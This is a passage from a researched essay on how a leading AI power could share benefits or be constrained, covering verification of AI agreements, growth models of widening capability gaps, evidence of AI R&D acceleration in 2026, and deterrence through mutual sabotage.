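- The company could place data centres and copies of its models abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything.
- Governments could write the investors' rights into treaties.
- Rich and influential people in the host country could own shares, which would give them a reason to oppose a seizure.
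- Foreign governments could hold keys to the data centres, which would shut down unless enough of them kept sending approval. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four approvals, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs, but no country could do so alone.

Like shared law, treaties and influential investors restrain the host only while it needs other people's cooperation. The keys are a stronger restraint because they don't depend on the host's courts, but a host planning to break its promises could secretly build a data centre without them. The keys would also give foreign governments a new way to disable the leader.

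A share of the profits also does not include the right to use the technology. Bostrom thought the host might restrict sales of its best AI to other countries, so rivals such as China might continue their own projects even if they held many shares. He thought the shares might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. They might persuade a rival to stop only if circumstances changed, for instance if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

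Governments could instead own the project together. The research organisation Forethought has taken Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had a large enough lead in the early 1960s to build the network alone. The United States chose a joint project partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

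The 1964 agreement gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over some of its European partners. Members received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the inventions. The United States also agreed to negotiate a new agreement later, and did so. From 1973 its share of the votes could not exceed 40 percent, and an American company that had been running the system began to hand over management.

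Intelsat is better evidence than a proposal because the United States, which led it, gave up control as it had promised. But keeping that promise did not endanger the country. Armed forces had their own satellites, and no member could have conquered the others by controlling telephone calls. The United States still wanted its partners' goodwill. A leader that expected to become permanently safe would have more to gain by refusing to renegotiate.

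Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a way to deal with this danger. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive part of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

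Half the data centres would be in the United States, so the American government would again be best placed to break the agreement. Each founder's leadership would therefore have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models' weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a model, and divide them among the founders. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This would make a stored model much harder to steal. But a data centre needs the weights in usable form while it runs the model, so whoever controls the building may have a chance to copy them.

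Some founders would also have power that does not depend on the project's rules. For example, the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that print advanced chips. This threat works as long as the United States needs new machines. Forethought acknowledges that many such threats look unlikely today.

A company could also promise to give away part of its future profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating a large part of any extraordinarily high future profits for the benefit of humanity. If a clause took half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output, and world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe $900 billion. The promise costs the company little when it is made, because such profits seem unlikely. People outside the leading group would not have to buy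 shares to benefit.

The company's directors could break this promise to share profits by hiding them, spending them on expansion or rewriting the clause. A court could enforce a well-drafted contract, but only if someone had the right to sue and the government did not seize the money first. OpenAI has already changed a similar arrangement. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced this system with ordinary shares that had no limit on returns, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and obtained concessions, but most of the people whom the original arrangement was meant to benefit had no say.

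| Proposal | Who could most easily break the promise | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Shares open to the world | The host government | Data centres abroad, treaties, influential investors, shared keys |
| A jointly owned project | The strongest member | Kill switches, divided model weights, partners' control of chip supplies |
| A pledge of future profits | The company's directors, or a government that seizes the money | Courts and regulators |

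The pledge is the easiest to adopt and gives those who are behind the least protection against a very powerful leader. Joint ownership protects them better because they would hold machines and materials that the leader needs. However, the leader would have to hand over some control before it was safe.

### What inspectors could check

Groups that are behind could rely on an agreement to limit AI only if they could check that the others were keeping it. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, they would need to check that members had stopped training frontier models outside the joint project. A law that paced development in several countries would need similar checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that known data centres are being used as their owners declare, and confirming that nobody is using hidden ones. At known data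 centres, inspectors could use security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, or sensors that record power use.

Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. Barnett (2026) wrote in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. A few factories make nearly all such chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He analysed a plan under which states would ban training above a certain amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory.

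Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers have moved them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because hidden data centres would be hard to detect. States may also refuse to let rivals into military sites that contain AI chips. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the benefits of their existing AI.

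Checks become much weaker once someone has trained a dangerous model. It can run on a few chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett therefore thought an agreement should prevent anyone from training such models.

Better methods make even this harder. Barnett cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that the training time stays the same:

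| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it improves sixtyfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,704 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 412 | Fewer than 1 |

If inspectors ignored anyone with fewer than 100 chips, a hidden group could train the model in the seventh year at the slower rate, or in the second year at the faster rate. The faster rate probably could not continue for long, but even at the slower rate, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

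*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a limit on training. Developers can run a model for longer on each answer, train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. They might also spread a large training run over many small groups of chips, each below the limit. Inspectors could look for heavy data traffic between the groups, but skilled developers might disguise it.

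States could try to slow these improvements by restricting AI research, but research is harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, drew on a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knew of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips, which would make the project easier to detect.

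Scher listed 28 measures that might help, though some are not ready to use. Many involve people, because he estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, place auditors in their laboratories, or reward anyone who reported a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has ever done so.

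Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard a halt would be to verify. Their findings suggest that inspectors would be most likely to catch a jump that required a huge data centre, and much less likely to catch one that came from a better idea and a few chips. Measures aimed at researchers also lose much of their value if AI takes over the research. When a project employs hundreds of human scientists, there is always a risk that one of them will talk, but a project run by copies of an AI might need only a few people to know about it.

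## Does the gap keep widening?

The leader can reach a safe region by speeding ahead only if it keeps pulling away from everyone else. Sandberg expected it would, and he included equations in his February 1998 message to support this. The absolute gap grows in these equations, but he did not mention that the relative gap shrinks.

### Sandberg's equations

Sandberg gave each player a capability *Y* and assumed that player *n* improves at the speed

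*Y*ₙ′ = *kY*ₙ + *l*(*S* − *NmY*ₙ)

Here *k* is the rate at which a player grows by its own efforts, *S* is the total capability of all players, and *N* is the number of players. The constant *l* measures diffusion, and *m* measures how much players lose by sharing. Every player receives *l* times the total and gives up *lNm* times its own capability. If *m* is 0, players lose nothing by sharing, as when researchers put their results online. If *m* is 1, players above the average lose exactly what players below it gain, as when a government redistributes money.

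Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows how the absolute gap between them changes. Both players receive the same amount from the total, so that term cancels and the gap grows at the rate *k* − *lmN*. If players lose nothing by sharing, the gap grows at the full rate *k*, however quickly ideas spread. At one point Sandberg wrote that sharing without loss would keep the differences constant, but his own equation contradicts this. The gap closes only if *lmN* is larger than *k*, which means the leader gives up a great deal by sharing. In his words, "just helping others wont bridge the gap". He thought the internet was reducing what players lose by sharing and therefore expected differences to grow.

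The relative gap behaves differently. Adding up the equations for all players shows that the total grows at the rate *k* + *lN*(1 − *m*). That is faster than the absolute gap grows, so the gap as a share of the total shrinks at the rate *lN*. Suppose there are two players who start at 10 and 1, with *k* = 0.05, *l* = 0.005 and free sharing:

| Year | Leader | Player behind | Absolute gap | Ratio |
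|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 40 | 9 | 31 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 165 | 56 | 110 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2,887 | 1,551 | 1,336 | 1.9 |

After 50 years the absolute gap is twelve times as large, but the leader is only three times as capable as the player behind, down from ten times at the start.

The cost of sharing has no effect on the ratio between the players, although Sandberg concluded that redistribution stops working when sharing becomes cheap. If *m* is 1 in this example, the players reach about 100 and 34 after 50 years, which is still about three to one. The absolute gap is smaller only because both players are poorer. In a war the ratio probably matters more than the absolute gap, because a side's chance of winning depends on how its strength compares with its opponent's.

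The ratio falls partly because everyone has the same *k*. Suppose instead that the leader grows by 7 percent a year through its own efforts and the other player by 5 percent. With the same diffusion, the ratio settles at about 4.2, whether it starts at 10 or at 1. If the leader guards its secrets well enough to cut *l* from 0.005 to 0.001, the ratio settles at about 20. In Sandberg's model, diffusion keeps the ratio finite even when the leader grows faster, though the ratio can be very large. Sandberg had doubted that diffusion could keep the differences finite.

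### Growth that feeds on itself

In Sandberg's story of the two neighbours, better equipment lets the first neighbour improve faster, so its growth rate should rise with its capability. The equations leave out this effect, which made the story persuasive, because *k* never changes. Hanson replied the next day, urging people to start from standard economic models of growth "rather than just making up functional forms".

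Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later reviewed many such models. One of the simplest is *Y*′ = *gY*^*φ*, in which *φ* determines how strongly capability feeds back into growth:

- If *φ* is 1, growth is exponential. Two players who share nothing keep the same ratio forever.
- If *φ* is below 1, the ratio shrinks even without diffusion. With *φ* = ½ and *g* = 2, players who start at 100 and 25 reach 400 and 225 after ten years, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.8.
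- If *φ* is above 1, there are increasing returns. Whoever is ahead grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio rises.

Suppose, for example, that *Y*′ = 0.01*Y*² and the players start at 2 and 1:

| Year | Leader | Player behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The leader's capability would become infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the growth first. The size of the final gap depends on when that happens. If growth levels off around year 25, the leader ends up three times as capable as the player behind, but if it continues until year 49, the leader ends up 51 times as capable.

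Increasing returns also make copying less effective. Suppose the follower always has what the leader had five years earlier. In year 45 the follower has 10 to the leader's 20, but in year 49 it has only about 17 to the leader's 100. Under steady exponential growth, the same delay would keep the ratio between them constant.

Sandberg's review found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in these models, and that growth would probably become extremely fast if minds could be copied, as AI or emulated brains could be. Some economists had chosen equations that rule out explosive growth because they thought it unrealistic. Sandberg answered that a model can describe the next few decades well even if it fails later.

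### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applied increasing returns to whole countries, using the same kind of curve as in the example above. He asked whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson noted that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

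Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thought the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimated that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would have 200 units to their 75, or 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

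A bloc with a small majority of world output would take a long time to become dominant. If two blocs start with 55 and 45 percent and follow Davidson's curve without trading, the larger one has 76 percent by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and 96 percent only after it has grown a hundredfold. If growth runs into limits before then, the smaller bloc remains a serious rival.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world economy would also be expensive. The United States, for instance, would have to work out for itself how to make ASML's chip-printing machines. Davidson thought a leader might accept this. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

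He found diffusion the most convincing objection. AI can design a machine, but someone has to build it, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, for example, whose workers would use it to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that were making American companies rich. It would also have to stop spies, hackers, and anyone who bought a product to take it apart.

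Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thought this effort was most likely to come from a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, for instance by extending existing chip export controls. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

The members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about one another. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Shared ideology is the weaker safeguard, because an alliance formed against a common rival may lose its purpose once the rival no longer matters.

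A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings. The world's total is worth about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of these and had nine months before a rival caught up in AI, its factories would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson estimated elsewhere that after AGI they would double about once a year, which would take almost nine years. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve greatly before the company started building. Governments would also have those months or years to step in.

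Even a leader that outgrew everyone might lose its lead if technology has a ceiling, as Sandberg had noted. Davidson pointed out that the leader could avoid this by claiming the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. Others could then learn everything the leader knew and still have far less energy and material. He was unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, since other countries would want their share.

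### Why growth may not run away

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used standard growth economics to ask what an economic explosion would require. In his analysis, people's reluctance to save normally holds growth down, because the faster they expect to get richer, the higher the return they want before they will put off spending. But growth becomes explosive as the share of the world's capital used to make more capital approaches the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps.

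Hanson estimated that 34 percent of the world's capital was going into making more capital in 1995, and he assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors keep half of the benefits. With his other figures for that year, the model gives:

| Share of capital used to make more capital | Total yearly return that investments must produce | Yearly growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 2% |
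| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

The return in the middle column is hard to reach because even the worst project that anyone still invests in has to produce it. A technology would therefore have to improve almost every kind of investment at once, and most run into bottlenecks instead. For example, if generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would save little at first because, according to Hanson, most of what they pay is for delivery. He thought a single invention was unlikely to cause an explosion, but that all new technologies together might cause one in about a century and a half.

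His model describes the world as a whole, so it can't be used to predict who gets ahead. But it requires investors to keep less than the full benefit of what they invest in, so in an explosion a good deal of the benefit would spread to others. Those others might still all belong to the leading country. The model also assumes that investors have human levels of patience and that the population grows slowly. AI workers that could be copied in large numbers would make the second assumption false, and perhaps the first.

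By September 1998 Sandberg had become more sceptical of his own argument. He had looked at how quickly earlier technologies had spread. Usually a few enthusiasts and rich people adopted them first, most of the population soon followed, and then adoption levelled off. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost nobody but the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable part of the population did. Adoption also seemed to be getting faster. Sandberg argued that gene therapy would create a hereditary upper class only if it took longer than a human generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely.

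He added that one has to compare how fast technologies spread with how fast new ones appear. Suppose an invention takes ten years to reach those behind. If an important one appears every 20 years, those behind are level with the leader half the time. If one appears every two years, they are always about five inventions behind.

The need for many specialists also made him doubt that a small group could get far ahead in everything, since hiring them all would make the group large. AI may weaken this argument, since one system can know many fields. But a group of AIs in a data centre would still need chips, power stations and the people or robots to build them.

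In October 2000 Sandberg wrote only that exponential growth "might also imply exponential growth of differences". He later had a different reason to expect a lasting gap. Some people might stay behind because of their own values or habits even if everyone were free to join the leaders, and giving them money or rights would not change this.

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024), made the most detailed case against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argued that this claim needs unusually strong evidence because fast growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. The actual figure this year is a little over eight billion.

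Thorstad next argued that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. But between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the trend continued only because companies spent far more on research.

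This slows growth, but growth could still keep accelerating. Suppose that whenever AI doubles in capability, the amount of research it can do also doubles. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within four years. If each requires three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. The 18-fold fall in chip research productivity was spread over about 21 doublings, so each needed only about 14 percent more research than the last. If every doubling of chip capacity had by itself raised the amount of research by more than 14 percent, progress would have sped up.

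Thorstad doubted that research ability rises nearly as fast as computing power. He noted that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good argument against assuming that AI progress must accelerate out of control. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a gap would be, because linear improvement can still produce a decisive lead. For example, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 91 percent of the available points.

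He also pointed out that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times faster. Physical limits also slow progress. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and building mines, factories and power stations takes time. These obstacles make it less likely that AI will improve a thousandfold in a few months, but a much smaller improvement might be enough for a leader to frighten everyone else.

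### The AI lead in 2026

AI companies publish enough about their models for others to estimate how far apart they are. The most useful comparison is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates:

| Date of estimate | What the estimate covers | How far open models were behind |
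|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning from photos about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The average gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose slightly, from about 7 points in Epoch's earlier estimate to 8 points in the first months of 2026. The larger figures from the autumn come from narrower tests, so they don't show that the overall gap has doubled. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, and that these models were closing the gap.

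The real lead could be larger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observed that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but this is true on both sides. The Cipher Brief quoted security specialist Carlos Perez as saying that China's unpublished models could make its gap with the United States smaller or larger than it looks.

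A six-month lead is short compared with the four-year American atomic monopoly. But as Kokotajlo argued, each month of lead is worth more when research speeds up, so the gap in capability can widen even if the lag in time stays the same.

The clearest evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

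The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, a version of Epoch AI's index, gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also limited diffusion by removing from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

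METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents were completing 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that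 involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

These numbers do not translate directly into faster progress, as OpenAI warned, because research has many bottlenecks. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, the agents would have to do 90 percent of the work. The agents' weakest skills therefore matter more as their other skills improve.

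A single faster year also cannot show whether AI research has increasing returns. Better tools might have raised the growth rate to a new steady level, or each improvement might make the next one come sooner. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the speed-up keeps increasing after that, increasing returns become the better explanation.

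Whether this widens the gap depends on who gets to use the tools. If every developer can buy equally good AI agents, all of them speed up together and the ratio between them need not change. A leader pulls away if it keeps its best agents for itself, or if others cannot afford to use as many. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, 1,000 researchers each working 250 days would use $600 million worth of AI a year.

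### From better models to more power

A better model gives its owner little military or economic advantage until people put it to use. The Cipher Brief argued that a lead of a few months means almost nothing to armed forces, which need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told it that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. Military AI needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who is responsible. It also has to work with equipment not designed for it and keep working when an enemy cuts its internet connection, but the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models only through the cloud.

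A country that is behind in research may therefore equip its forces first. Suppose the leader finishes a model today and needs 36 months to equip its forces with it. A rival finishes an equally good model seven months later but needs only 24 months to do the same. The rival's forces will have their model 31 months from today, five months before the leader's forces have theirs.

Civilian use is uneven too. The Cipher Brief cited a Stanford University survey in which the United States ranked only 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, while Singapore reached 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates 54 percent. Neither Singapore nor the Emirates makes the leading models. This supports Sandberg's later view that technology can spread quickly from those who invent it, although a country that buys access to a model instead of being able to build one can lose that access if the seller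 withdraws it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly that they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing difference between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work, such as running an army or a company.

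Slow absorption gives those behind more time to notice a lead and respond, but absorption may not stay slow, because AI agents could take over part of the work of fitting new systems into old organisations. Some uses also need very little absorption. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker could use a method like that within days, without retraining an army or building a factory.

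## Would those behind strike first?

A rival that sees the leader pulling away can copy it, bargain with it or attack it. Attacking a powerful state is usually the most dangerous choice, and a government would have to believe four things before making it:

1. The lead will become decisive unless somebody stops it.
2. Time is short, so the rival cannot afford to wait and see.
3. A strike would work.
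4. The leader's retaliation would be bearable.

Serious doubt about any one of these can hold the rival back. Suppose it counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and expects retaliation to cost it 20. It sees a 50 percent chance that the lead will become decisive, and a 60 percent chance that a strike would prevent this. Striking now saves it 30 on average, which is more than the 20 it expects to lose, so it attacks. Changing one belief at a time gives a different answer:

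| What the rival believes | Average loss a strike now would avoid | Cost of retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 20 | Strike |
| The lead has only a 30% chance of becoming decisive | 18 | 20 | Hold back |
| A strike has only a 30% chance of working | 15 | 20 | Hold back |
| Retaliation would be twice as costly | 30 | 40 | Hold back |
| In a year it will know whether the lead is decisive, and can still strike then | 30 | 20 | Wait |

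In the last case, half the time the lead turns out not to be decisive and the rival does nothing. The other half of the time, the rival strikes, saving 60 but losing 20. Waiting is therefore worth 20 on average, while striking now is worth only 10.

Whether the rival attacks also depends heavily on how bad it expects domination to be. If it counts domination as a loss of 1,000, it will attack even if it sees only a 10 percent chance that the lead is decisive and a 30 percent chance that a strike would work.

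### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected governments to adopt all four beliefs about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that the leader might use superintelligence to overwhelm everyone else, as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage any project that looked close to success.

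They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a worried rival would move up a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spying on the leader's AI projects.
2. Sabotaging them covertly.
3. Attacking them openly by computer.
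4. Physically attacking data centres or their power supply.
5. Attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why it might help for a rival to escalate step by step. The leader can back down at any stage, and the rival can find out whether a mild attack is enough before trying a worse one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat to deter a dash for dominance because large AI projects are expensive and easy to damage. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) noted that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader that expects to lose its project just before finishing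 has less reason to start, and might do better to go slowly and let others inspect its work.

For MAIM to last, each side's projects have to stay vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It also recommends that governments tell one another which projects they would attack, and work towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

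### Red lines and visibility

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) points out that AI development has no equally clear trigger. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But automation is arriving gradually. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, and there was never an obvious reason to start a war during that time. MIRI added that a red line at full automation leaves almost no room for error because it comes just before the feared outcome.

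Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a government trying to enforce a vague limit on research would have to decide both where the limit is and whether its rival has crossed it.

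A government that had fallen behind would often have to decide whether to strike with poor information. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than comparable American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold worried that a government might overlook a real breakthrough, or might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

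If rivals rarely make a dash for dominance, most alarms will be false even when intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is making such a dash. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 percent of the years when this is happening and in 10 percent of the years when it isn't. About five out of six alarms would then be false.

Even invited visitors have trouble measuring progress inside a laboratory. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data but could give only a rough estimate of the speed-up there. A foreign intelligence agency would normally have much less data.

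Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI thought this reasoning was circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to attack whenever a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. The government would have to threaten something else the rival values, which would make the confrontation wider and more dangerous. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them, because outsiders can see these activities more easily. States would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

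Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan, MAIM. That is true, and frightened states might attack each other either way. But governments that have prepared for sabotage and announced it in advance may act sooner on a false alarm.

### Dispersed computing and fast progress

A strike has to do enough damage to matter. Wildeford and Delaney noted that developers could spread training across many sites, hide some of them, or move to another site after an attack. MIRI thought sabotage would usually only delay a project, since developers save their work as they go and can return to an earlier version. In simulations of a race between the United States and China, the players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but did not stop.

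A delay to both sides may not change who wins. If the leader needs 24 months and its rival 30, and each delays the other by ten, they finish after 34 and 40 months. The rival is still six months behind, though it may benefit from the extra time to reach an agreement or improve its defences.

The threat may also fail to persuade the leader to stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of wrecking the project, carrying on still gives the leader a 20 percent chance of success, compared with none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja responded that the leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They added that ignoring repeated warnings would show others that the leader's intentions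 were hostile, which could justify stronger measures. Deterrence would then depend mostly on the severest measures on the ladder, which are also the most likely to lead to war.

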